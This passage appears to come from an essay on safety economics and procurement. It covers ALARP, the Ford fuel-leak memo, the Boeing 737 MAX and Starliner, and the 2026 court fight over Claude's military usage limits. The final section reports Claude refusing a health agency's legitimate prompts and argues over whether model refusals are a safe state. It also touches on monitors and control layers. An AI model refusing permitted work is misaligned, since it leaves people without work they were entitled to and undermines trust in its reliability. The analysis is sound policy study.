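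On these figures, the American approach is stricter than the British test at a factor of 3 but more lenient than that test at a factor of 10. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile an apparent conflict between the British principle and conventional cost-benefit analysis. The two do conflict in principle, but a regulator can change the result just as much by changing the value assigned to a life as by adding a factor.

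### Ford's fuel-leak calculation

The most notorious calculation of this kind is from 1973. Grush and Saunby, two Ford employees, wrote *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires* for the American road safety regulator, which was considering a rule to limit fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. They compared the cost of meeting the rule with the burns and fires it would prevent:

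| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost:** vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |
| **Benefit:** deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| **Benefit:** serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| **Benefit:** burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits come to $49.5 million and the rule would have cost 2.8 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The British test, at a factor of 3, would have made the modification compulsory even with a life valued at $200,000.

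A present-day value of life reverses the American result too. US consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973, so the modification would now cost about $77 a vehicle, or $960 million in all. At $14.2 million a life, preventing the 180 deaths alone would be worth $2.6 billion, more than two and a half times the cost. The benefits would exceed the costs at any value above about $690,000 a death in 1973 money, or around $5 million today. The US Department of Transportation was already using $9.1 million for 2012.

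The old figure of $200,000 was low mainly because the regulator had based it largely on the earnings a person would have produced had they lived, with only a small allowance for suffering. By that method, a retired person's death costs society very little. The modern value is based on what people would pay to be safer, which is usually much more than their lost wages.

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Schwartz, shows that the memo was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer, and the $200,000 represented a loss to society, not a legal settlement. Many accounts instead describe the memo as Ford's reason for not fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind. They say Ford compared the price of a repair with what it would pay burn victims in court.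 However, in 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a rear-end fire in a Pinto, based on other evidence about what the company knew of the tank.

### Objections to pricing lives

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a life. The US Department of Transportation replies that it values reductions in risk, not "life as such". That is fair, since nobody asks a particular person what they would accept to die. A company that refuses to name a figure still implies one through its decisions. Turning down the cheap trip at £300,000, for example, implies that preventing one expected death is worth less than about £11 million to the company, even if nobody has worked that out.

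The method is harder to defend when one group saves the money and another bears the risk. A walker on the footpath gains nothing if the water company buys a cheaper trip, and nobody asks what the walker would accept. The British limits on individual risk help because they apply however large the saving is. The disproportion factor also favours the person exposed, but neither safeguard gives that person a say in the decision.

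Basing the value on what people would pay also raises a question of fairness, because rich people can pay more for safety than poor people. Governments largely avoid this problem within a country by using one average for everybody, but it remains between countries. The British value is about a quarter of the American one, though British lives are not worth less. A company that sells the same machine in both countries would have trouble using this gap to defend two levels of protection.

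The most practical objection is that a company can get the answer it wants by adjusting the inputs, because the probability of a rare accident, the cost estimate and the disproportion factor are all uncertain. HSE demands that companies use cautious inputs and test how much the result changes when those inputs vary. This works if someone with access to the company's records checks the analysis, but ORR says it does not routinely scrutinise companies' decisions on what is reasonably practicable.

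### Does financial pressure make systems less safe?

These calculations count the whole loss to society, but a company's own loss is much smaller. Of the £2,264,000 that HSE attributes to a fatal injury, the employer bears £111,200, or about 5 percent, and the victim bears most of the rest. If the water company counted only an employer's share, the cheap trip would be worth about £3,000 to it instead of £54,000. A burst would also wreck the station and damage the company's reputation, and ORR found that concern for reputation often appears to drive safety decisions on the railways. Still, a company short of money has a reason to cut spending that mainly benefits other people.

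Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident and incident rates, particularly at smaller carriers. Less profitable airlines may spend less on safety, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used injury records from individual American workplaces to study what happened when companies unexpectedly gained or lost cash. Injury rates rose when cash fell, dropped when it increased, and were higher at companies with more debt. Companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, so saving money on safety does not seem to have served shareholders well.

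Investors can also create pressure when a company has plenty of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared American companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that only just met forecasts had significantly higher injury and illness rates. They had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which suggests that managers were straining to reach the target.

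More recent evidence supports this, though it concerns owners with a reputation for cutting costs. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell sharply and stayed lower after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. One explanation is that these companies no longer had to meet quarterly profit forecasts.

All three workplace studies measure injuries to employees, which are common enough to count. They provide less evidence about the rare failure of a vessel or control system. They also rely on companies to report injuries, and a company under pressure may report fewer of them, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

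The best counter-evidence comes from nuclear power. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies whose income depended on selling power. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors before and after the sale with reactors that had not changed hands. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. Meltdowns are too rare for the data to show whether their likelihood changed, but the data do show that a stronger profit motive need not make day-to-day operation less safe. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner loses money quickly when something goes wrong. The water company has no such incentive to maintain its trip, because a failed trip costs it nothing until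 the pressure rises.

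## How purchase terms become design requirements

The contractor that builds the pump station has even less reason than the water company to worry about a failed trip, because it will have been paid and left by the time the pressure rises. During construction, its behaviour depends largely on the contract's measurable terms. The water company can specify and check a price, a completion date and a flow of 50 litres a second, but it cannot easily specify how carefully an electrician should seal a sensor against damp or how hard an engineer should look for shared causes of failure.

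### What a contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem to work out when a government should run a service, such as a prison, and when it should hire a private firm. In the model, whoever runs the service can put effort into improving quality or cutting costs. Cutting costs also lowers quality, but it does not breach the contract, which is too vague to rule it out. Both parties can see that quality has dropped, but neither could prove it in court. The contractor can therefore make the cut without asking and keep the whole saving.

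Let *e* be the money spent looking for savings, *c(e)* the savings found and *b(e)* the value of the quality lost. The two parties together do best if the search stops when one more pound of effort brings in only one more pound of saving, after subtracting the lost quality:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor ignores the lost quality, so it continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too far.

Suppose spending *e* pounds on a search for savings at the pump station saves 200√e pounds, and the client loses half that amount in quality. The table compares the best result for both parties with what a contractor and the water company's own engineer would each do. The engineer needs the company's approval for each change and, in the model, bargains for half of the net saving.

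| Who decides | Spent on the search | Saved | Quality lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties, acting as one | £2,500 | £10,000 | £5,000 | £2,500 |
| Contractor | £10,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Company's own engineer | £625 | £5,000 | £2,500 | £1,875 |

The contractor makes £10,000 and the client loses the same amount, so the search achieves nothing overall. The engineer does too little, but the result is still better. If bidders expect to make £10,000 this way, competition may push their prices down by that much, which compensates the client but not the walkers on the footpath.

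In Hart and colleagues' model, costs are always lower with a contractor, but quality can be higher or lower. It can be higher because a contractor has a stronger incentive than an employee to find improvements, since it can negotiate a higher price for them. Using employees makes most sense when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and there is little to gain from new ideas. The problem of harmful cost-cutting largely disappears if customers can judge quality for themselves and choose between competing suppliers, because a supplier that cuts quality has to accept a lower price.

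That last remedy is a bad fit for protective devices. In the model, the client at least notices when quality falls, but a badly sealed sensor can work for years before damp gets in. The problem is therefore probably worse for safety equipment than the model predicts.

### Fixed price or cost-plus

A supplier on a *fixed-price* contract receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs. On a *cost-plus* contract, the client reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the supplier gains little by choosing a cheaper sensor but also has little reason to avoid waste.

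Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain the choice between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts by the cost of making changes after signing. A client has to pay for a detailed design, and the parties have to renegotiate whatever the design leaves out. Fixed prices encourage savings but make renegotiation difficult, so in their model, cost-plus contracts are better for complex projects. In an earlier version (Bajari and Tadelis, 1999), they are also better when finishing early is worth more.

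Changes are expensive even on simple jobs. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) estimates that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts made up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. The same share of the pump station's £1.5 million would be £112,500 to £210,000.

This matters for safety because hazard analysis often leads to design changes. Suppose the designer discovers halfway through construction that the relief valve is too small. Under a fixed price, the contractor will ask for more money to change it, which gives the client's project manager a reason to hope the original valve is adequate. Under cost-plus, the contractor can fit a bigger valve and bill the client. But the client then pays for every overrun, and may cut testing if it runs short of money.

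### The Southwest clause

A purchase contract can also attach a price directly to a matter of safety. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The main source is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. Its tone toward Boeing is openly angry, so it helps to separate the documents it cites from the conclusions it draws.

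The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. Under the contract, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

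In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some other customers because they lacked simulators. Boeing had already announced in July 2014 that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA gave even provisional approval.

An airline can reasonably want a new aircraft that its pilots can learn quickly, and similar controls may well prevent mistakes. But the clause made the price depend on a safety decision that the regulator had not yet made. This gave the company that knew most about the aircraft a large financial interest in a particular outcome.

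Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Designers therefore had to keep the new aircraft similar enough to the earlier 737 for pilots to learn the differences on a computer in 16 hours or less. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer as a check on the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. According to the committee, managers rejected it because of its cost and because it could have made simulator training necessary. The indicator might not have prevented either crash.

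### How the aim affected MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any action from the pilots, so it could also push the nose down when they did not want it to.

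Boeing recognised early that MCAS might lead to a simulator requirement. In June 2013 employees planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 system. They warned in the minutes that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", which is direct evidence of their motive. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency.

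The evidence about the pilots' manual is less clear. In March 2016 Teal and the head of the MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The redesign had a technical purpose, which was to meet certification requirements for how the aircraft behaves near a stall, and the committee says it is unclear whether anyone coordinated it with the request to the FAA. Either way, pilots lost their description of MCAS just as it became more powerful.

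After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, so the existing analysis covered a weaker MCAS. The equivalent at the pump station would be fitting a bigger pump and keeping the hazard study for the smaller one.

Boeing was also relying on pilots to respond quickly if MCAS acted when it should not. The FAA assumes in its guidance that a pilot will respond to such a fault within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". A single test cannot establish how long pilots take on average, but this was a company test pilot, and most airline pilots would not know that MCAS existed. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company told the committee that it found no record of sharing them with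 the FAA, and that it had no obligation to.

Boeing's pilots had a role similar to that of the operator who answers the pump station's alarm, so a realistic estimate of their response should have determined how reliable the rest of the system had to be. A slow response called for better training, a better design or both, but the design objective discouraged adding training.

The link between the commercial aim and the single sensor is weaker. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. In 2015 one of the authorised employees asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, and Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that design. The committee criticised the choice but did not tie it to the Southwest clause. There may be an indirect link. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification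 that would have brought closer scrutiny. Describing MCAS as part of an old system probably made it easier to overlook, although this is an inference. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds.

### The crashes and Boeing's defence

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, until the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

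The purchase terms were one of several factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. This gives some support to Boeing's assumption that pilots could deal with the fault, but it took a third person to identify it. The captain did not record that the crew had used the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used. A mechanic had also just installed the faulty sensor, which a repair firm in Florida had rebuilt.

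After the first crash, Boeing maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the training manual, because MCAS did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety. It proposed teaching pilots about the system through printed material alone. That is hard to reconcile with its own simulator test. Boeing has a stronger argument that the aircraft complied with the regulations, as the FAA also suggested. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule, but argues that if an aircraft can comply and still crash twice in five months, the rules need to change.

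The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS with each other. It also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize when several warnings sound at once. Boeing had argued that installing it would be impractical and too expensive. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner family without the system, and pilots in both crashes faced several warnings at once.

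The criminal case against Boeing lasted almost five years. In January 2021 the company admitted two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The Justice Department then agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, over the objections of many victims' families.

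The 2021 settlement alone cost Boeing more than six times the largest rebate it could have owed Southwest, so avoiding the rebate was a bad bet even in purely financial terms. But nobody had budgeted for two crashes, whereas the rebate was a definite sum in a signed contract.

### Starliner

NASA bought Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, at a fixed price. In 2014 it agreed to pay Boeing up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion for a competing capsule. Boeing has since lost around $2 billion on the project.

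On its first, uncrewed test flight in 2019, Starliner failed to reach the station because of a timer error. Boeing had tested the flight software in segments rather than in one full-length run, which would probably have revealed the error. This looks like the cost-cutting that the Hart model predicts, but Boeing denied that cost was the reason. Under the fixed price, Boeing also had to pay for a second test flight, so the contract penalised a failure that everyone could see.

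In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the station. Helium leaked on the way, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached. Boeing believed it could bring the crew home safely. NASA was less confident and returned the capsule empty, and the astronauts came back with SpaceX in March 2025. NASA could overrule its supplier because it was an expert client and could examine the data itself. Southwest had no comparable way to find out about MCAS.

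SpaceX also had a fixed-price contract and has carried crews since 2020, so the fixed price alone cannot explain Starliner's troubles. A fixed price may do more harm when a project is already late and losing money, because each additional test then adds to the supplier's losses.

### Terms that protect safety

A client can write a contract that makes safety harder to cut. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS manual advises buyers to start before the contract is signed, by including their safety targets in the invitation to tender and asking bidders about their safety staff, their past performance and any enforcement action against them. Buyers should reject any bidder whose answers show that it is not competent. This protects careful bidders as well as the public, since a firm that has budgeted for proper safety work will otherwise tend to lose to one that has not.

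The contract should state who manages each risk and who may accept it. It should require the contractor to supply its safety data in a form the ministry can audit, and to give the ministry's safety authorities access. The contractor is also responsible for its subcontractors' work. A right to see the data would help with the problem in the MAX case, where a troubling test result stayed inside the company for years. But that right is useful only to a client with staff who can understand the data, and an airline buying a certified aircraft normally leaves that review to the regulator.

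The manual includes a sample questionnaire in which bidders say whether they will link their safety documents to project milestones. If the client pays at those milestones, safety work has a payment and a due date, like the rest of the job. The water company could hold back £100,000 until the trip has passed its test with the outlet valve closed, so putting off the test would cost the contractor money. But the company can tie payment only to work that someone can check, and a contractor may concentrate on passing the test and neglect the damp sensor.

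An independent safety auditor can look for problems of that kind. The questionnaire asks the bidder to propose an auditor and show that the auditor is independent of the main contractor. It would be safer for the client to choose and pay the auditor itself, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever proposed them.

ASEMS also argues for prescriptive rules, which specify how to build something and not just what it must achieve. One advantage is that they are "less susceptible to corruption by programme or resource considerations". A contractor under pressure can adjust the assumptions behind a probability of failure but cannot easily dispute a rule such as "Fit two separate pressure sensors." The manual acknowledges that such rules can be unsuitable for new technology and can discourage further improvements. They make the most sense for familiar equipment, where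 the industry has already learned from past accidents.

These terms would do little good in a contract that also penalises the supplier for an unwelcome safety decision. An airline that wants to keep its training costs down could instead compare the likely training bill for each aircraft before choosing one, and accept the risk that the regulator will require more training. If it guessed wrong, it would pay for some simulator time, but its supplier would have one less reason to keep quiet about a new system.

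## When the buyer of an AI model sets the safety terms

Southwest could influence Boeing only through the price. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, can also exclude a supplier on national security grounds. It excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, in March 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Two courts have since reviewed the exclusion under different laws, and one found it unlawful while the other upheld it.

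### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

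Claude Gov came with a looser usage policy than the commercial product. By January 2026 the policy allowed the department, for example, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target, decides to attack and launches the strike by itself.

These two limits existed only in a written policy. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Like the pressure rating on the water company's second-hand vessel, the policy could protect people only if the department followed it.

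Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. That is an engineering objection, which a better model could resolve. On surveillance, Anthropic also worried about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main objection, which gets stronger as models improve, was that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was never written to address.

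### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, extended the demand to other suppliers. His memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* required every department contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" provision. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

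A specification of "any lawful use" includes no task, operating conditions or tolerable failure rate, so the buyer must decide whether a model is good enough for a particular job. There is a reasonable case for this, because the department knows its missions and is accountable for them, and its own safety standard already lets the responsible official decide how much risk to accept. But that official needs to know how the model fails, and the developer will probably know much of that first.

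According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, both of which Anthropic prohibited. If that was accurate, the two sides disagreed less about how to use Claude than about whether a supplier could enforce limits on the department. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

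Two incidents added to that concern. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If he is right, the department had good reason to object, because nobody should have to wait for a supplier to answer the phone during a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

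In the second incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The department's record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or the ethics of the operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

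At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later treated the threat to invoke the act as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. That inference is persuasive, although a military that depends heavily on a supplier could distrust it and still fear losing it.

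Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

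Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar language, but the differences helped produce opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
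| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the first definition and that the government had punished it for criticising the department in public. She also examined the safety argument in a four-page memorandum, in which Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the department did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. An installed model does not change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic would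 have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving it.

The department then cited a different danger, that Anthropic might secretly build its policies into a future model whatever the contract allowed. Deleting two limits from the contract would not change how a model is trained, so, as Judge Lin pointed out, Anthropic could not have removed this danger by signing.

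In the appeals court decision *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. He wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

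The majority mainly feared that a model would refuse at the wrong moment. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could use training to enforce its contract limits, so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

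The one case that Judge Lin describes is weak evidence for such refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything. The incident still shows that a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct a legitimate government user, so a buyer should test for this.

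According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the supplier's motive. Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other threats. Ignoring the motive makes some engineering sense, since a valve that closes for a good reason still cuts off the water, but the reading is very broad. The pump station's trip also denies the operator a function on purpose, and it would be odd to call the firm that installed it a threat to the water supply. The statute does have other limits, as Hegseth had to determine that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

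One less intrusive measure would have been to let the contract end. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. But ending the contract would not have removed Claude from other defence contractors' products, so the department had some reason to consider other measures. It could have required those contractors to disclose where they used Claude and to keep it out of critical functions. Judge Lin found nothing in the department's record showing which less intrusive measures it had considered.

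Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. According to MeriTalk, she argued that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

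Openness about limits matters for safety as well as law, because a buyer that knows about a limit can test for it or give the job to another system. But the department can't predict everything Claude might refuse from Anthropic's two contract limits, because a model trained on broad principles could decline a task that no contract mentions. This is probably the department's best technical argument, but it applies to any supplier that trains its models to refuse harmful requests.

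On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported in Law360. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

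For now, the appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's order against the wider ban also stands, so companies can still use Claude elsewhere. Michael has described Anthropic's restrictions as broader than the courts did. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Judge Lin's account includes only the two limits, and RedState reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development.

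### Is refusal a safe state?

Anthropic and the department disagree about what happens when Claude does nothing. Anthropic thinks keeping the model out of lethal decisions prevents wrongful killings, while the department thinks the model may stop working when soldiers depend on it. Both can be right, because whether refusal is a safe state depends on the task and on what information the model has.

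Suppose an air-defence system detects an object that is either an incoming missile or an airliner with a broken transponder. If it is a missile and the system holds fire, 50 people will die. If it is an airliner and the system shoots it down, 150 will die. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile. The expected deaths are:

- holding fire: 50 × *p*
- firing: 150 × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is 0.75. Below that, holding fire is safer, and above it, firing is.

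Anthropic worries that the model may misjudge *p*. If the model estimates *p* at 90 percent when it is really 60, it will fire. Firing would lead to 60 expected deaths, compared with 30 for holding fire. The department worries that the model won't fire however strong the evidence is. At 99 percent, refusing would lead to 49.5 expected deaths, compared with 1.5 for firing. Making the model more willing to fire would address the department's concern but worsen Anthropic's, unless the model also became better at telling missiles from airliners.

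For surveillance, refusal is usually much closer to a safe state. If a model declines to compile files on a million Americans, analysts lose some information and might miss a plot, but they can still investigate particular suspects by other means. There is also normally time for a person to review the decision, which there may not be with a missile on the way.

Anthropic's limits were also designed to apply before a task began. They barred the department from giving Claude certain jobs at all, so Claude would not abandon those jobs halfway. The department would have to use people or another system from the start, and it could plan for that. A refusal that comes from training is more dangerous because it may first appear after people have begun to rely on the model. The majority linked the two kinds of limit by reasoning that Anthropic could train the contract limits into the model. That is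 possible, but the department could have tested for it.

A useful requirement would specify how often the model may refuse a valid order. If the department will accept one refusal in 1,000, it could run 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use. If it sees no refusals, it can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below that limit. By the same method, if it will accept only one wrong target in 100,000 decisions, it needs about 300,000 tests without an error. It would have to repeat both sets of tests for every replacement model. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations gives no failure rate for either danger, so the two sides seem to have argued about reliability for months without discussing a specific rate.

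An enemy will try to create situations the testers did not think of, and the model may behave differently in them. At the hearing in May, Katsas said there was still a concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same uncertainty supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. If nobody can predict when a model will refuse to fire, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that it will fire only at the right targets.

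A refusal is less of a risk to the department if a person or a second system can take over at once, which engineers call a fail-operational arrangement. The backup has to work differently from the first system, since two copies of the same model may refuse the same order. The department would still need a backup if it switched suppliers, because another company's model may also stop or make a mistake.

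The department kept relying on Claude for a time. According to Freedom Bunker, it used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This suggests that commanders thought losing Claude suddenly was a greater risk than keeping it. It does not prove that the department's fear was insincere, because removing a system during a war is also dangerous, and Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition.

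### What other suppliers can learn from this

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks were collapsing. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He had an obvious interest in criticizing a competitor's deal, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

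Unlike a contract limit, a layer of this kind might be able to block an action while the model is working. If so, it could also block the wrong action, which is the failure the department says it fears from Claude. If it can only record what happens, like the monitor on Claude Gov, it may help investigators afterwards but will not stop a strike. The department could reasonably prefer a layer it controls, since it could then decide when to switch it off. That would settle who has authority over the system, but the public's protection would depend on how the department chose to use the layer.

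The exclusion also makes it riskier for a supplier to speak up. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand the technology. They had an interest in the outcome, but the incentive they describe is real. A supplier that finds that its model confuses ambulances with military trucks should tell the buyer and rule out that use until it has fixed the problem. After the appeals ruling, its lawyers may instead advise it to agree to any lawful use and let the department find the fault in the department's own tests.

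## What clients keep from designers and regulators

Clients have their own reasons to keep quiet about a fault. If the water company in the invented example never gave its designer the examiner's report that lowered the surge vessel's pressure limit, the remedy would depend on why it didn't.

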